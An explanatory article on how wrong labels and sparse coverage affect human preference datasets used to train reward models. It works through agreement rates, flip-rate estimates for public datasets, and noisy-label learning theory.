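# Label noise and rare-case coverage in human preference data as datasets grow

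## What are preference data, label noise and rare cases?

Human preference data are records of which of two AI responses a person preferred. Developers of language models collect them because most people can tell which of two answers is better, while far fewer could write the ideal answer themselves. The method built on these records is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, mention datasets ranging from 16,000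 comparisons, for the question-answering system WebGPT, to 2.9 million, for Meta's Llama 2.

Datasets of every size share two defects. Some of the labels are wrong, and some kinds of question hardly appear at all.

### From one prompt to a trained reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" A language model generates two responses. Response A explains in three sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, so the user should check with a pharmacist first. Response B fills a page under neat headings and wrongly states that the two never interact. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads both and clicks on A. The prompt, the two responses and the click, which is called the label, make up one preference pair, or comparison.

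Some projects collect more than a choice between two options. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie between two clips, which counted as half a vote for each. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. One person produces all 36 from a single reading of the prompt, so the number of comparisons can overstate how much independent evidence a dataset holds.

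The pairs train a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Its builders usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with clicks they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

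P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would pick A. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Pairwise data can identify only differences between scores, not their absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

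Training then adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. For each pair the loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With a score difference of 1, a click on A gives a loss of 0.31 and a click on B gives 1.31. The size of the slope of the loss equals one minus the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice, so it is 0.27 for a click on A, which moves the scores apart, and 0.73 for a click on B, which moves them closer. These effects cancel when 73 of every 100 clicks go to A. A Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts a minority of clicks on B, and without them the fit could not find the right gap.

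Judging whether one of those clicks is wrong requires a standard other than the click itself. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) offers as a standard the evaluation the person would give after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. A label is wrong if it favors the response that does worse on that evaluation, and the flip rate, written η, is the probability that a label is wrong. If people chose exactly as Bradley and Terry assumed, the flip rate would fall as the difference between the two responses' scores grew, from 27% at a difference of 1 to 0.7% at a difference of 5.

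People also make mistakes on easy choices. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so this is equivalent to flipping 5% of labels, however large the difference between the clips. At a difference of 5, the better clip is then chosen 94% of the time instead of 99%. Shen and colleagues use a simpler method in their experiments, swapping the chosen and rejected responses of each pair with a fixed probability.

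Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula assumes each response has a fixed true utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The difference between the biases for two responses is assumed to be an independent draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. They also point out that a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between competing chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Because the reward model cannot average over repeated comparisons of the same response, it has to rely on comparisons involving similar responses. Correct labels on other drug questions can therefore offset a mistaken label on the ibuprofen question, if the dataset contains other drug questions.

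### How the labels reach the language model

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. In the two-stage route, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually its own starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on.

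Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the policy π that best trades reward against the penalty has the form

π(response) = π₀(response) · e^(r/β) / Z

where π₀ is the reference model and Z is a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Subtract one response's score from the other's and Z cancels, which leaves a score difference made up entirely of probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put into the Bradley-Terry loss, it becomes

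loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

and ordinary training on the pairs can minimise this directly. At β = 0.1, a score difference of 1 means that the policy has multiplied the odds of A over B by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and, with it, the exposure to wrong labels. Its update gives most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders against the label, and a flipped label on an otherwise well-learned pair is exactly such a pair.

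Preference training is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes newer recipes that rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still ends with a mixture of checkable problems and general preference tuning.

### Random error, systematic error and real disagreement

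Annotators who see the ibuprofen pair will not all choose A, and much of the literature calls this disagreement "noise". The word covers three different things, and adding data affects each differently.

Random errors are independent from label to label. One tired annotator might misread A as saying that ibuprofen is safe, while another might hit the wrong button. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of making such an error. If three of them label the pair and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong result falls to 2.8%, and more labels shrink it towards zero.

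Systematic error is error that many annotators share in the same direction. For example, if none of the annotators knows any pharmacology, 70% might choose B because it is long and sounds confident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both mechanisms, verbosity bias and confidence bias, among the common faults of preference data. A majority vote of three annotators would then be wrong 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single annotator. A reward model fitted to these choices would score A 0.85 *below* B, and more labels of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, uses the split between systematic and random variation to decide what counts as structure that a model can learn. Shared error is a problem because it is systematic, and so learnable by this criterion.

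Real disagreement can arise if we replace B with a response C that is as accurate as A but declines to discuss the drugs and tells the user to take nothing until a doctor approves. One annotator thinks adults should get the facts and decide for themselves, and chooses A. Another puts caution first and chooses C. Neither would change their choice, however long they thought about it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that obscures a true label, and counts disagreement rooted in personal beliefs as signal. A flip rate has no meaning here until someone decides whose judgement is the standard. Liu and colleagues list the candidates: an average over everyone, a subgroup, the individual user, or some robust aggregate.

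Some preferences, such as a liking for long answers, are hard to classify under these definitions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this liking as a bias, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, count it as a difference of taste. Their example is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Both classifications can be right. Someone who wants the long answer about necklaces has made no mistake, but most people who picked the long answer about ibuprofen would change their minds if they learned it was false.

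With one anonymous label per pair, nobody can tell which kind of disagreement produced the labels. If 60 of 100 clicks favour A over C, that split could come from a single shared score difference of 0.41 with ordinary random scatter, or from a population in which 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer C. Some researchers give each annotator a reliability factor that multiplies the score difference. At a difference of 1, an annotator with a factor of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This factor can represent how careful annotators are but not how their values differ, because no positive factor turns a preference for A into a preference for C.

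Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no preference and click only because the task requires it. Others agree about the responses but interpret the instructions differently, taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. They say disagreement is mostly random error only when annotators share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They propose repeating or rewording a question for the same person to see whether the answer holds. This would catch the tired annotator, but the project would still need a pharmacist to catch the errors of someone whom B's confident tone misleads every time.

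### Rare cases and coverage

A rare case is a kind of prompt or response that makes up a very small share of the data. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is like the ibuprofen question. InstructGPT's reward-model dataset, which had 33,000 prompts, would contain about three such questions, and a dataset of a million prompts would contain about 100. With only three examples, each labelling error matters. At a flip rate of 10%, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three labels is wrong.

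How rare a type of prompt is depends on how finely one sorts the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues sorted theirs by task, from text generation at 45.6% down to extracting information at 1.9%. None of these categories looks especially scarce, but a question about drug interactions would fall under "open QA", at 12.4%, and the table doesn't show how many such questions the dataset contains, if any.

Coverage is the degree to which the dataset has enough of each kind of pair that the reward model will have to judge. The most familiar part is coverage of prompts. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so the annotators had judged very few responses to prompts in Tamil.

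A dataset can cover many kinds of prompts but few kinds of responses. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of early versions of the model, which had learned only from written demonstrations. The policy changes during training and may start to produce kinds of responses that no annotator compared, such as an ibuprofen answer that cites an invented clinical trial. Developers who reuse a public dataset have this gap from the start, because another model wrote the responses.

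Preference data also depends on who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and state that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group of people. Adding prompts does not change who those people are, so if none of them has ever taken blood pressure tablets, a dataset a hundred times larger from the same people will still lack the point of view of someone who has.

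### Why size matters to both problems

As a preference dataset grows, extra labels on the same or similar pairs average out random error, and extra pairs can cover cases that the dataset has missed. Both come out of the same budget, so spending more on one leaves less for the other.

Suppose a project can afford 30,000 labels, and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped at random. If it labels 30,000 different pairs once each, it should expect about 3,000 wrong labels and three examples of the one-in-10,000 question. If it instead labels 10,000 pairs three times each and takes the majority, it should expect about 280 wrong labels and one example of the question.

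Liu and colleagues treat such choices as a problem of experimental design. Their formula counts a pair as informative when its two responses differ strongly in the features that the reward model uses and the outcome is uncertain. Pairs from an uncovered area tend to score well because they test features that earlier pairs did not. The formula also includes the choice of annotator, and the project could spend part of its money on having a pharmacist label the medical pairs. Of the purchases considered here, only hiring the pharmacist addresses the annotators' shared bias toward response B.

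## How many preference labels are wrong, and does the share change as datasets grow?

A pharmacist could settle which answer about ibuprofen is right, but for most preference pairs no expert can settle which answer is better. Researchers therefore estimate the flip rate indirectly, usually by asking two people to label the same pairs and counting how often they agree.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured agreement while collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Shen and colleagues quote the agreement rate for that data as 76%, but the rate varied with who did the labelling and what they labelled. On pairs of summaries from one early model, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across all the training data, labellers agreed with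 one another 72% of the time. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers.

Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 fall both above and below these. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs found agreement of about 80%. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers other media as well as text, used a small group of PhD students as annotators, and their labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. Alpha is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With two equally common labels, 0.701 would correspond to agreement of about 85%. The project also discarded 23% of its samples because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

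*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own preferences. Ten participants chose between pairs of chatbot replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one reply much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The latter rate is hard to distinguish from chance. Because each person was compared only with themselves, differences in values between people cannot explain any of this inconsistency.

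### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose every label has the same flip rate η, and errors are independent of one another. Two labels agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − η)², or if both are wrong, which has probability η². The agreement rate a is then

a = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η)

and solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% implies a flip rate of about 16%, not 27%. If two people each label the same 100 pairs, they disagree on 27, and each disagreement contains exactly one wrong label. Both people are wrong on another two or three pairs, which adds about five wrong labels. In total, about 32 of the 200 labels are wrong. By the same calculation, 80% agreement implies a flip rate of 11%, and 68% implies 20%.

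A result from Stiennon and colleagues can be used to test whether labellers' errors are independent. An agreement rate of 72% between labellers implies a flip rate of 17%. If the errors were independent, a majority of three labellers would be wrong only 7.5% of the time, and agreement with the researchers, who also make mistakes, should rise from 72% to 78%. It rose to 77%, which is close to the prediction, but the study's other agreement rates have margins of 2 to 4 points, and the test cannot detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share.

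The assumption that every pair has the same flip rate is harder to defend. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the most difficult comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and when difficulty varies, the average flip rate is higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, if people tossed a coin on 54% of pairs and never erred on the rest, they would agree 73% of the time, but 27% of their labels would be wrong. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with an average flip rate of 16% to 27%, if errors are independent and no pair misleads most people. The majority-vote result is evidence against the upper end, because a majority of three coin tosses is no more reliable than a single toss.

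Some pairs mislead most people, and agreement rates cannot reveal this. The equation for a has a second solution, 1 − η, so flip rates of 30% and 70% produce the same agreement. In the ibuprofen example, 70% of annotators wrongly chose the long, confident response. Two annotators picked at random would agree 58% of the time, and the formula would give a flip rate of 30%. The formula also fails when annotators discuss their choices, because their labels are no longer independent. When Stiennon and colleagues talked comparisons over, their agreement rose to about 95%, which the formula would convert to a flip rate below 3%.

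### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Wrong labels also end up in the test set. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-back pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. If the reward model picks the truly better response with probability p, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, the measured accuracy is

m = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

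At a flip rate of 16%, a perfect reward model would score 84%, while one that guesses at random would score 50% at any flip rate. The measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate. Here that factor is 0.68, so a ten-point improvement in true accuracy raises the test score by 6.8 points.

The agreement rate is the score another annotator would get if tested in the same way as a reward model. It is lower than the highest score a reward model can reach, though the two are often confused. An annotator with a flip rate of 16% picks the better response 84% of the time and matches another such annotator 73% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better response would match such an annotator 84% of the time, 11 points above the agreement rate.

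Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers whose data was used in training and 69.6% on the others. Correcting for label noise gives true accuracies of about 83% and 79%, so the reward model was roughly as good as one of its annotators, and accuracy fell by about 4 points on new annotators instead of 2.8. But if labellers always agreed on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, the highest possible accuracy would be 73%, and the same reward model would already be close to that limit. The two interpretations would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether to improve the model, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to choose between them.

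The correction fails if the reward model has learned the annotators' mistakes. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues scored reward models and AI judges from 2024 against votes from Chatbot Arena. On hard prompts, the best judge matched 68.6% of votes, and a naive baseline based on response length matched 59.8%. On pairs of responses whose correctness they could verify, that baseline averaged 46% accuracy, which is below chance. A reward model that favours length can therefore match more votes without getting better at picking correct answers.

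### Noise estimates for public datasets

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) state in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. They collected the range from earlier papers, and it counts every disagreement with a reference label as an error. For example, crowd workers disagreed with the reference labels on 19 to 37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The range equals the share of wrong labels only if the reference labels are all correct. If the reference labels contained as many mistakes as the labels under test, disagreement of 20 to 40% would mean that 11 to 28% of the labels under test were wrong.

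In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look inconsistent with the rest of the data. The last two columns below show what would follow if every flagged label were a random flip and no other label were wrong. The last column uses the effective sample size, which under random flipping is the number of pairs multiplied by (1 − 2η)².

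| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged | Highest possible accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% | 96% | 24,400 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% | 94% | 75,400 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% | 99% | 111,500 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% | 61% | 15,600 |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% | 52% | 700 |

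The table does not show that the share of wrong labels rises as datasets grow. The three smaller datasets look clean and the two largest look very noisy, but the figures for the largest two cannot be flip rates. If 48% of the labels in SHP, a dataset of comparisons between Reddit comments, were random flips, a model could learn no more from its 355,456 labels than from about 700 clean ones, and nothing could predict more than 52% of them. Yet one reward model in the results that Gao and colleagues collected disagreed with only 26.3% of SHP labels, so it matched almost 74%. In the same collection, AI judges matched about 70% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where a flip rate of 39% would allow at most 61%. Random flips have no pattern for a judge to learn, so most of the flagged labels must be something else.

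A likely explanation is that the method assessed responses individually. Pan and colleagues model a single prompt with a single response, and their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues count for the Anthropic data, which would fit splitting each pair into two samples. If each response was labelled "chosen" or "rejected" on its own, a good response that lost to a better one would look like a labelling mistake.

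Judging a response without seeing the one it was compared with can by itself produce a large apparent error rate. Suppose annotators never err and each pair consists of two responses drawn at random from the same pool. A response better than 60% of the pool wins 60% of its comparisons, so someone who sees only that response should guess "chosen" and will be right 60% of the time. The best guess is right 90% of the time for a response at the 90th percentile and 50% of the time for one at the median. Averaged over the pool, it is right 75% of the time. A dataset with no wrong labels would therefore seem to have 25% wrong, and more if some prompts attract better responses than others.

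The low figures also need careful reading. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues started from scores for individual responses, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and labelled each score "above the median" or "not above". A flagged share of 3.6% means few of these labels looked out of place. It doesn't show how often someone comparing two HelpSteer responses would pick the worse one, which is a finer judgement when the scores are close. The tool also wouldn't catch a consistent mistake. If almost every annotator prefers confident answers, a classifier trained on their labels will predict the same preference, and a pharmacist's correct label will look suspicious because it differs.

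Because these estimates were low, Pan and colleagues treated the three datasets as ground truth in their experiments. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model often disagreed with preferences derived from the average human scores in HelpSteer and from the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback. The reward model may have been wrong in many of those cases, but the two checks measure different things.

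### How the datasets grew

As datasets grew, developers also changed who labelled them. The sizes below are in different units because some projects collected rankings or scores instead of single comparisons.

| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 16,000 pairs | people |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 64,832 pairs | contractors from a freelancing platform and two labelling firms |
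| UltraFeedback (2023) | about 64,000 prompts, with scored responses | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | about 161,000 training pairs | people |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 ranked prompts, or between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs | about 40 contractors |
| SHP (2022) | 355,456 samples | Reddit users, through their votes |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2.9 million pairs | Meta's annotators for 1.4 million; public datasets for the rest |
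| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 40 million pairs | people for a small part, AI models for most |

The public data used for Llama 2 included about a million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where votes show which answers readers liked. The 40 million pairs collected for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, include many that its developers discarded before training. Comparing error rates across these datasets and the summarisation project would mix the effect of size with the effects of different annotators, tasks and response sources.

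Some projects have instead collected more labels on fewer pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers.

### Why the error rate might rise

Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project depended on close supervision. They trained each labeller on a shared set of examples, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. They list the researcher time this took among the drawbacks of their method. A project with thousands of annotators cannot easily do the same. The 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues used came from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three votes each, which is too few to learn much about each person's reliability. Carelessness also matters in small studies. *Memory-Aware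 Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

Looser selection does not always lower agreement. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without a screening test, and this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The unscreened labellers may have been just as careful, or they may have used the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, which would raise both agreement and error.

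Better models can raise the flip rate even if annotators work as carefully as before. Shen and colleagues note earlier findings that people agree less often when two responses are similar in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flip rate rises from 27% at a score difference of 1 to 47.5% at a difference of 0.1. Each of these mistakes matters less because the two responses are nearly equal in quality, so this rise in the flip rate exaggerates the damage.

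The summarisation data show how the share of wrong labels can change as a single project's dataset grows. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, each between an early model's output and either a human-written summary or another of that model's outputs. They trained their last on about 64,700. Roughly half of the 17,600 comparisons added in the final round were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-trained policy, a kind of pair that the earlier rounds did not contain. The researchers agreed least on such pairs when the summaries were sampled with a lot of randomness. Their agreement was then 65%, which implies a flip rate of 23%, about twice the 11% implied by their 80% agreement on the easiest comparisons.

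The effect of AI labels on the flip rate is less clear. On MT-Bench, AI judges disagreed with the reference labels on 15 to 34% of pairs, a slightly lower range than for crowd workers. In *LegalRewardBench*, human annotators agreed with the automatic labels about as often as they agreed with one another. Switching from people to AI might therefore not change the flip rate. But it would make more of the error systematic, because a single judge that labels every pair repeats its mistakes throughout the dataset.

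SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, which a comment can collect because it is funny or because many people happened to see it. Even so, a reward model disagreed with 26.3% of the labels in SHP and 34.8% in the much smaller WebGPT dataset, whose labellers compared answers directly, according to figures that Gao and colleagues take from a single 2023 source. Easier pairs or the reward model's training data could explain part of the gap, but the result doesn't support a simple rule that larger datasets contain more errors.

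None of these studies enlarged a dataset under a fixed protocol while tracking the share of wrong labels. Stiennon and colleagues came closest. In most batches they included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones, and they checked whether labellers' preference between the two drifted. It stayed roughly constant, which suggests that labellers' tastes did not gradually change. The check is much less sensitive to growing carelessness. If labellers preferred the baseline 40% of the time with 16% of labels flipped, a rise to 25% flipped would move that figure only to about 43%. The team also made its quality procedures stricter as the project went on, so the protocol was not fixed.

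A direct test of whether the share of wrong labels changes would keep the labellers' instructions and the mix of easy and hard pairs constant, and have two labellers judge some of the pairs in every batch. Stiennon and colleagues already gave each labeller 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the extra work would be modest for a large project. Detecting a rise in the flip rate from 16% to 18% would take about 2,300 pairs labelled twice in each batch, because the rate at which the two labellers agree would fall by less than three points.

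## How much extra data makes up for wrong labels in supervised learning?

In supervised learning, a model studies labeled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and learns to label new ones. A classical result for two classes is that D labels, randomly flipped at a rate of η, are about as useful as D(1 − 2η)² correct ones. The effective sample sizes given earlier for public datasets use this rule. If annotators agree 73% of the time, the implied flip rate is 16%, and a model would learn about as much from the dataset as from a clean one 46% of its size. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits the model of random flips to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*.

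### Where the square comes from

Angluin and Laird imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, officers search every traveller, and the official checks a list of candidate rules, based on attributes such as nervousness or hairstyle, against the results. Some results are wrong because a search missed hidden goods or someone planted goods in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official keeps the rule with the fewest mismatches.

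Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of travellers. Its rate of disagreement with the search results follows the same arithmetic as a reward model's accuracy on noisy test labels:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

At a flip rate of 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the results, and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 26%. The gap between them is 6 points, compared with 10 if the results were all correct. With enough observations, the perfect rule will still show the lower disagreement rate at any flip rate below 50%. But random error in a measured percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many observations.

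The equation applies the same η to the travellers the rule misjudges and to those it judges correctly. This step assumes that label errors are independent of the input.

Modern classifiers adjust millions of parameters to reduce a loss instead of choosing from a list of rules, but the same factor appears. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to cancel the effect of random flips on the loss. When both classes flip equally often, their correction is

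corrected loss = [(1 − η) · loss(recorded label) − η · loss(other label)] / (1 − 2η)

If the model gives a photograph of a cat a score of 1 in favour of "cat", the logistic loss is 0.31 for the label "cat" and 1.31 for "dog", as with the two ibuprofen answers. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of the labels for such a photograph are "cat", the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the loss on the true label.

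The correction removes the error from the average but makes individual values more scattered. Swapping a label now changes the loss by 1/(1 − 2η) times as much, which is 1.67 instead of 1 when η = 0.2. The random error of an average is proportional to the scatter of the values divided by √D, so keeping that error constant takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. D noisy labels therefore have an effective sample size of D(1 − 2η)². In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the factor 1/(1 − 2η) multiplies the main term that shrinks with more data.

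A learner that counts mistakes doesn't need the correction if both classes flip equally often. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that the corrected count is then the ordinary count shifted by η and divided by 1 − 2η, so the ranking of models stays the same. Unequal flip rates do affect the ranking. Suppose 30% of cats are labeled "dog" but no dogs are labeled "cat". By a formula from Natarajan and colleagues, the best classifier for those labels calls an animal a cat only if the true chance that it is one exceeds 71%, instead of 50%. More labels of the same kind would not move that threshold, but weighting the two kinds of mistake differently would. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues tuned the flip rates on held-out data instead of assuming they knew them, and reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the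 labels corrupted.

The square rule is an approximation, and it overstates the value of noisy labels when the correct label is predictable. If experts split evenly over whether a blurry animal is a cat, flips weaken the signal without making the labels more variable, and the rule is exact. If 90% of experts would say "cat", flips also make the labels more variable. At a flip rate of 20%, 100 noisy labels then measure that percentage about as precisely as 17 clean ones, not the 36 given by the rule.

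General theory is even less exact. In Van Rooyen and Williamson's upper bound on the error, wrong labels have the same effect as shrinking the dataset from D examples to D(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. In their lower bound, which applies to every learning method, the effect is that of shrinking it only to D(1 − 2η). At a flip rate of 20%, the effective sizes are 36% and 60% of the original. Van Rooyen and Williamson did not know, in general, which bound was too loose.

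### What each flip rate costs

The table converts flip rates into lost data, measured in doublings of dataset size. Doublings are a convenient unit because performance usually improves by a similar or slowly shrinking amount with each one. At a flip rate of η, the number of doublings lost is 2·log₂(1/(1 − 2η)).

| Flip rate η | 100,000 labels are worth | Labels needed per clean label | Doublings lost |
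|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81,000 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 16% | 46,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 16,000 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | unlimited |

Raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 20% less than doubles the amount of data needed, while raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples it. Making annotators slightly more careful therefore helps little if they are already fairly careful, but could help a great deal if close to 40% of their labels are wrong.

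The last two columns don't depend on dataset size. At a flip rate of 20%, 10,000 labels are as useful as 3,600 correct ones, and 10 million are as useful as 3.6 million. In both cases, the project is 1.5 doublings of data behind one with perfect labels. Random flips slow learning by a constant factor, so a project of any size can make up for this flip rate if it can collect 2.8 times as many labels.

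Adding labels can make a dataset less useful if the new labels are worse than the old ones. Suppose a project has 10,000 labels with a flip rate of 10%, which are as useful as 6,400 clean ones, and adds 10,000 from a cheaper source with a flip rate of 40%. The average flip rate rises to 25%, and the 20,000 labels together are only as useful as 5,000 clean ones. If the project recorded each label's source and gave the worse labels less weight, the full set could be as useful as 6,800 clean labels. Without weighting, even a small addition to the original labels helps only if the new ones have a flip rate below 30%.

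Van Rooyen and Williamson wanted their bounds to guide this kind of purchase. They suggest multiplying the price of a label by the square of the largest value its corrected loss can take, and buying from the source with the lowest product. If we use the multipliers in the table instead, labels with a 20% flip rate are the better buy when they cost less than 44% as much as labels with a 5% flip rate. This comparison assumes one label per example, but asking several people to label the same example is another way to lower η.

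### Ten classes leave more room for noise than two

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) seems to show that label noise hardly matters. The experiments added randomly labelled copies of images to correctly labelled training sets, then tested neural networks on correctly labelled images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy was over 90% with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, which fall into ten categories, it was over 85% with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has far more categories, the correct category was among the network's top five predictions over 70% of the time with 5 random labels per clean one.

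The (1 − 2η)² rule accounts for much of this. If a dataset has n clean labels and αn random ones, the share of labels that carry information is 1/(1 + α), which takes the place of 1 − 2η. The total number of labels is n(1 + α), so the effective sample size should be proportional to

n(1 + α) / (1 + α)² = n / (1 + α)

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The formula predicts that the number of clean labels must grow by a factor of 51/11, or about 4.6, and it grew fivefold. Across all their experiments of this kind, Rolnick and colleagues describe the growth as slightly faster than proportional to the ratio of noisy to clean labels. The formula implies slightly slower than proportional growth, so it slightly underestimates how much noise increased the need for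 clean labels.

The network therefore appears immune to wrong labels in large part because it was trained on so many labels. If the 100-to-1 experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, then by the formula its labels would be equivalent to about 590 clean ones, three times as many as were enough for 90% accuracy.

Rolnick and colleagues also kept every clean label and added noisy labels, whereas an annotator's mistake replaces a correct label. Adding 20,000 random labels to 2,000 clean ones leaves an effective sample size of 182, but randomising the same proportion of a fixed set of 2,000 labels would leave 17.

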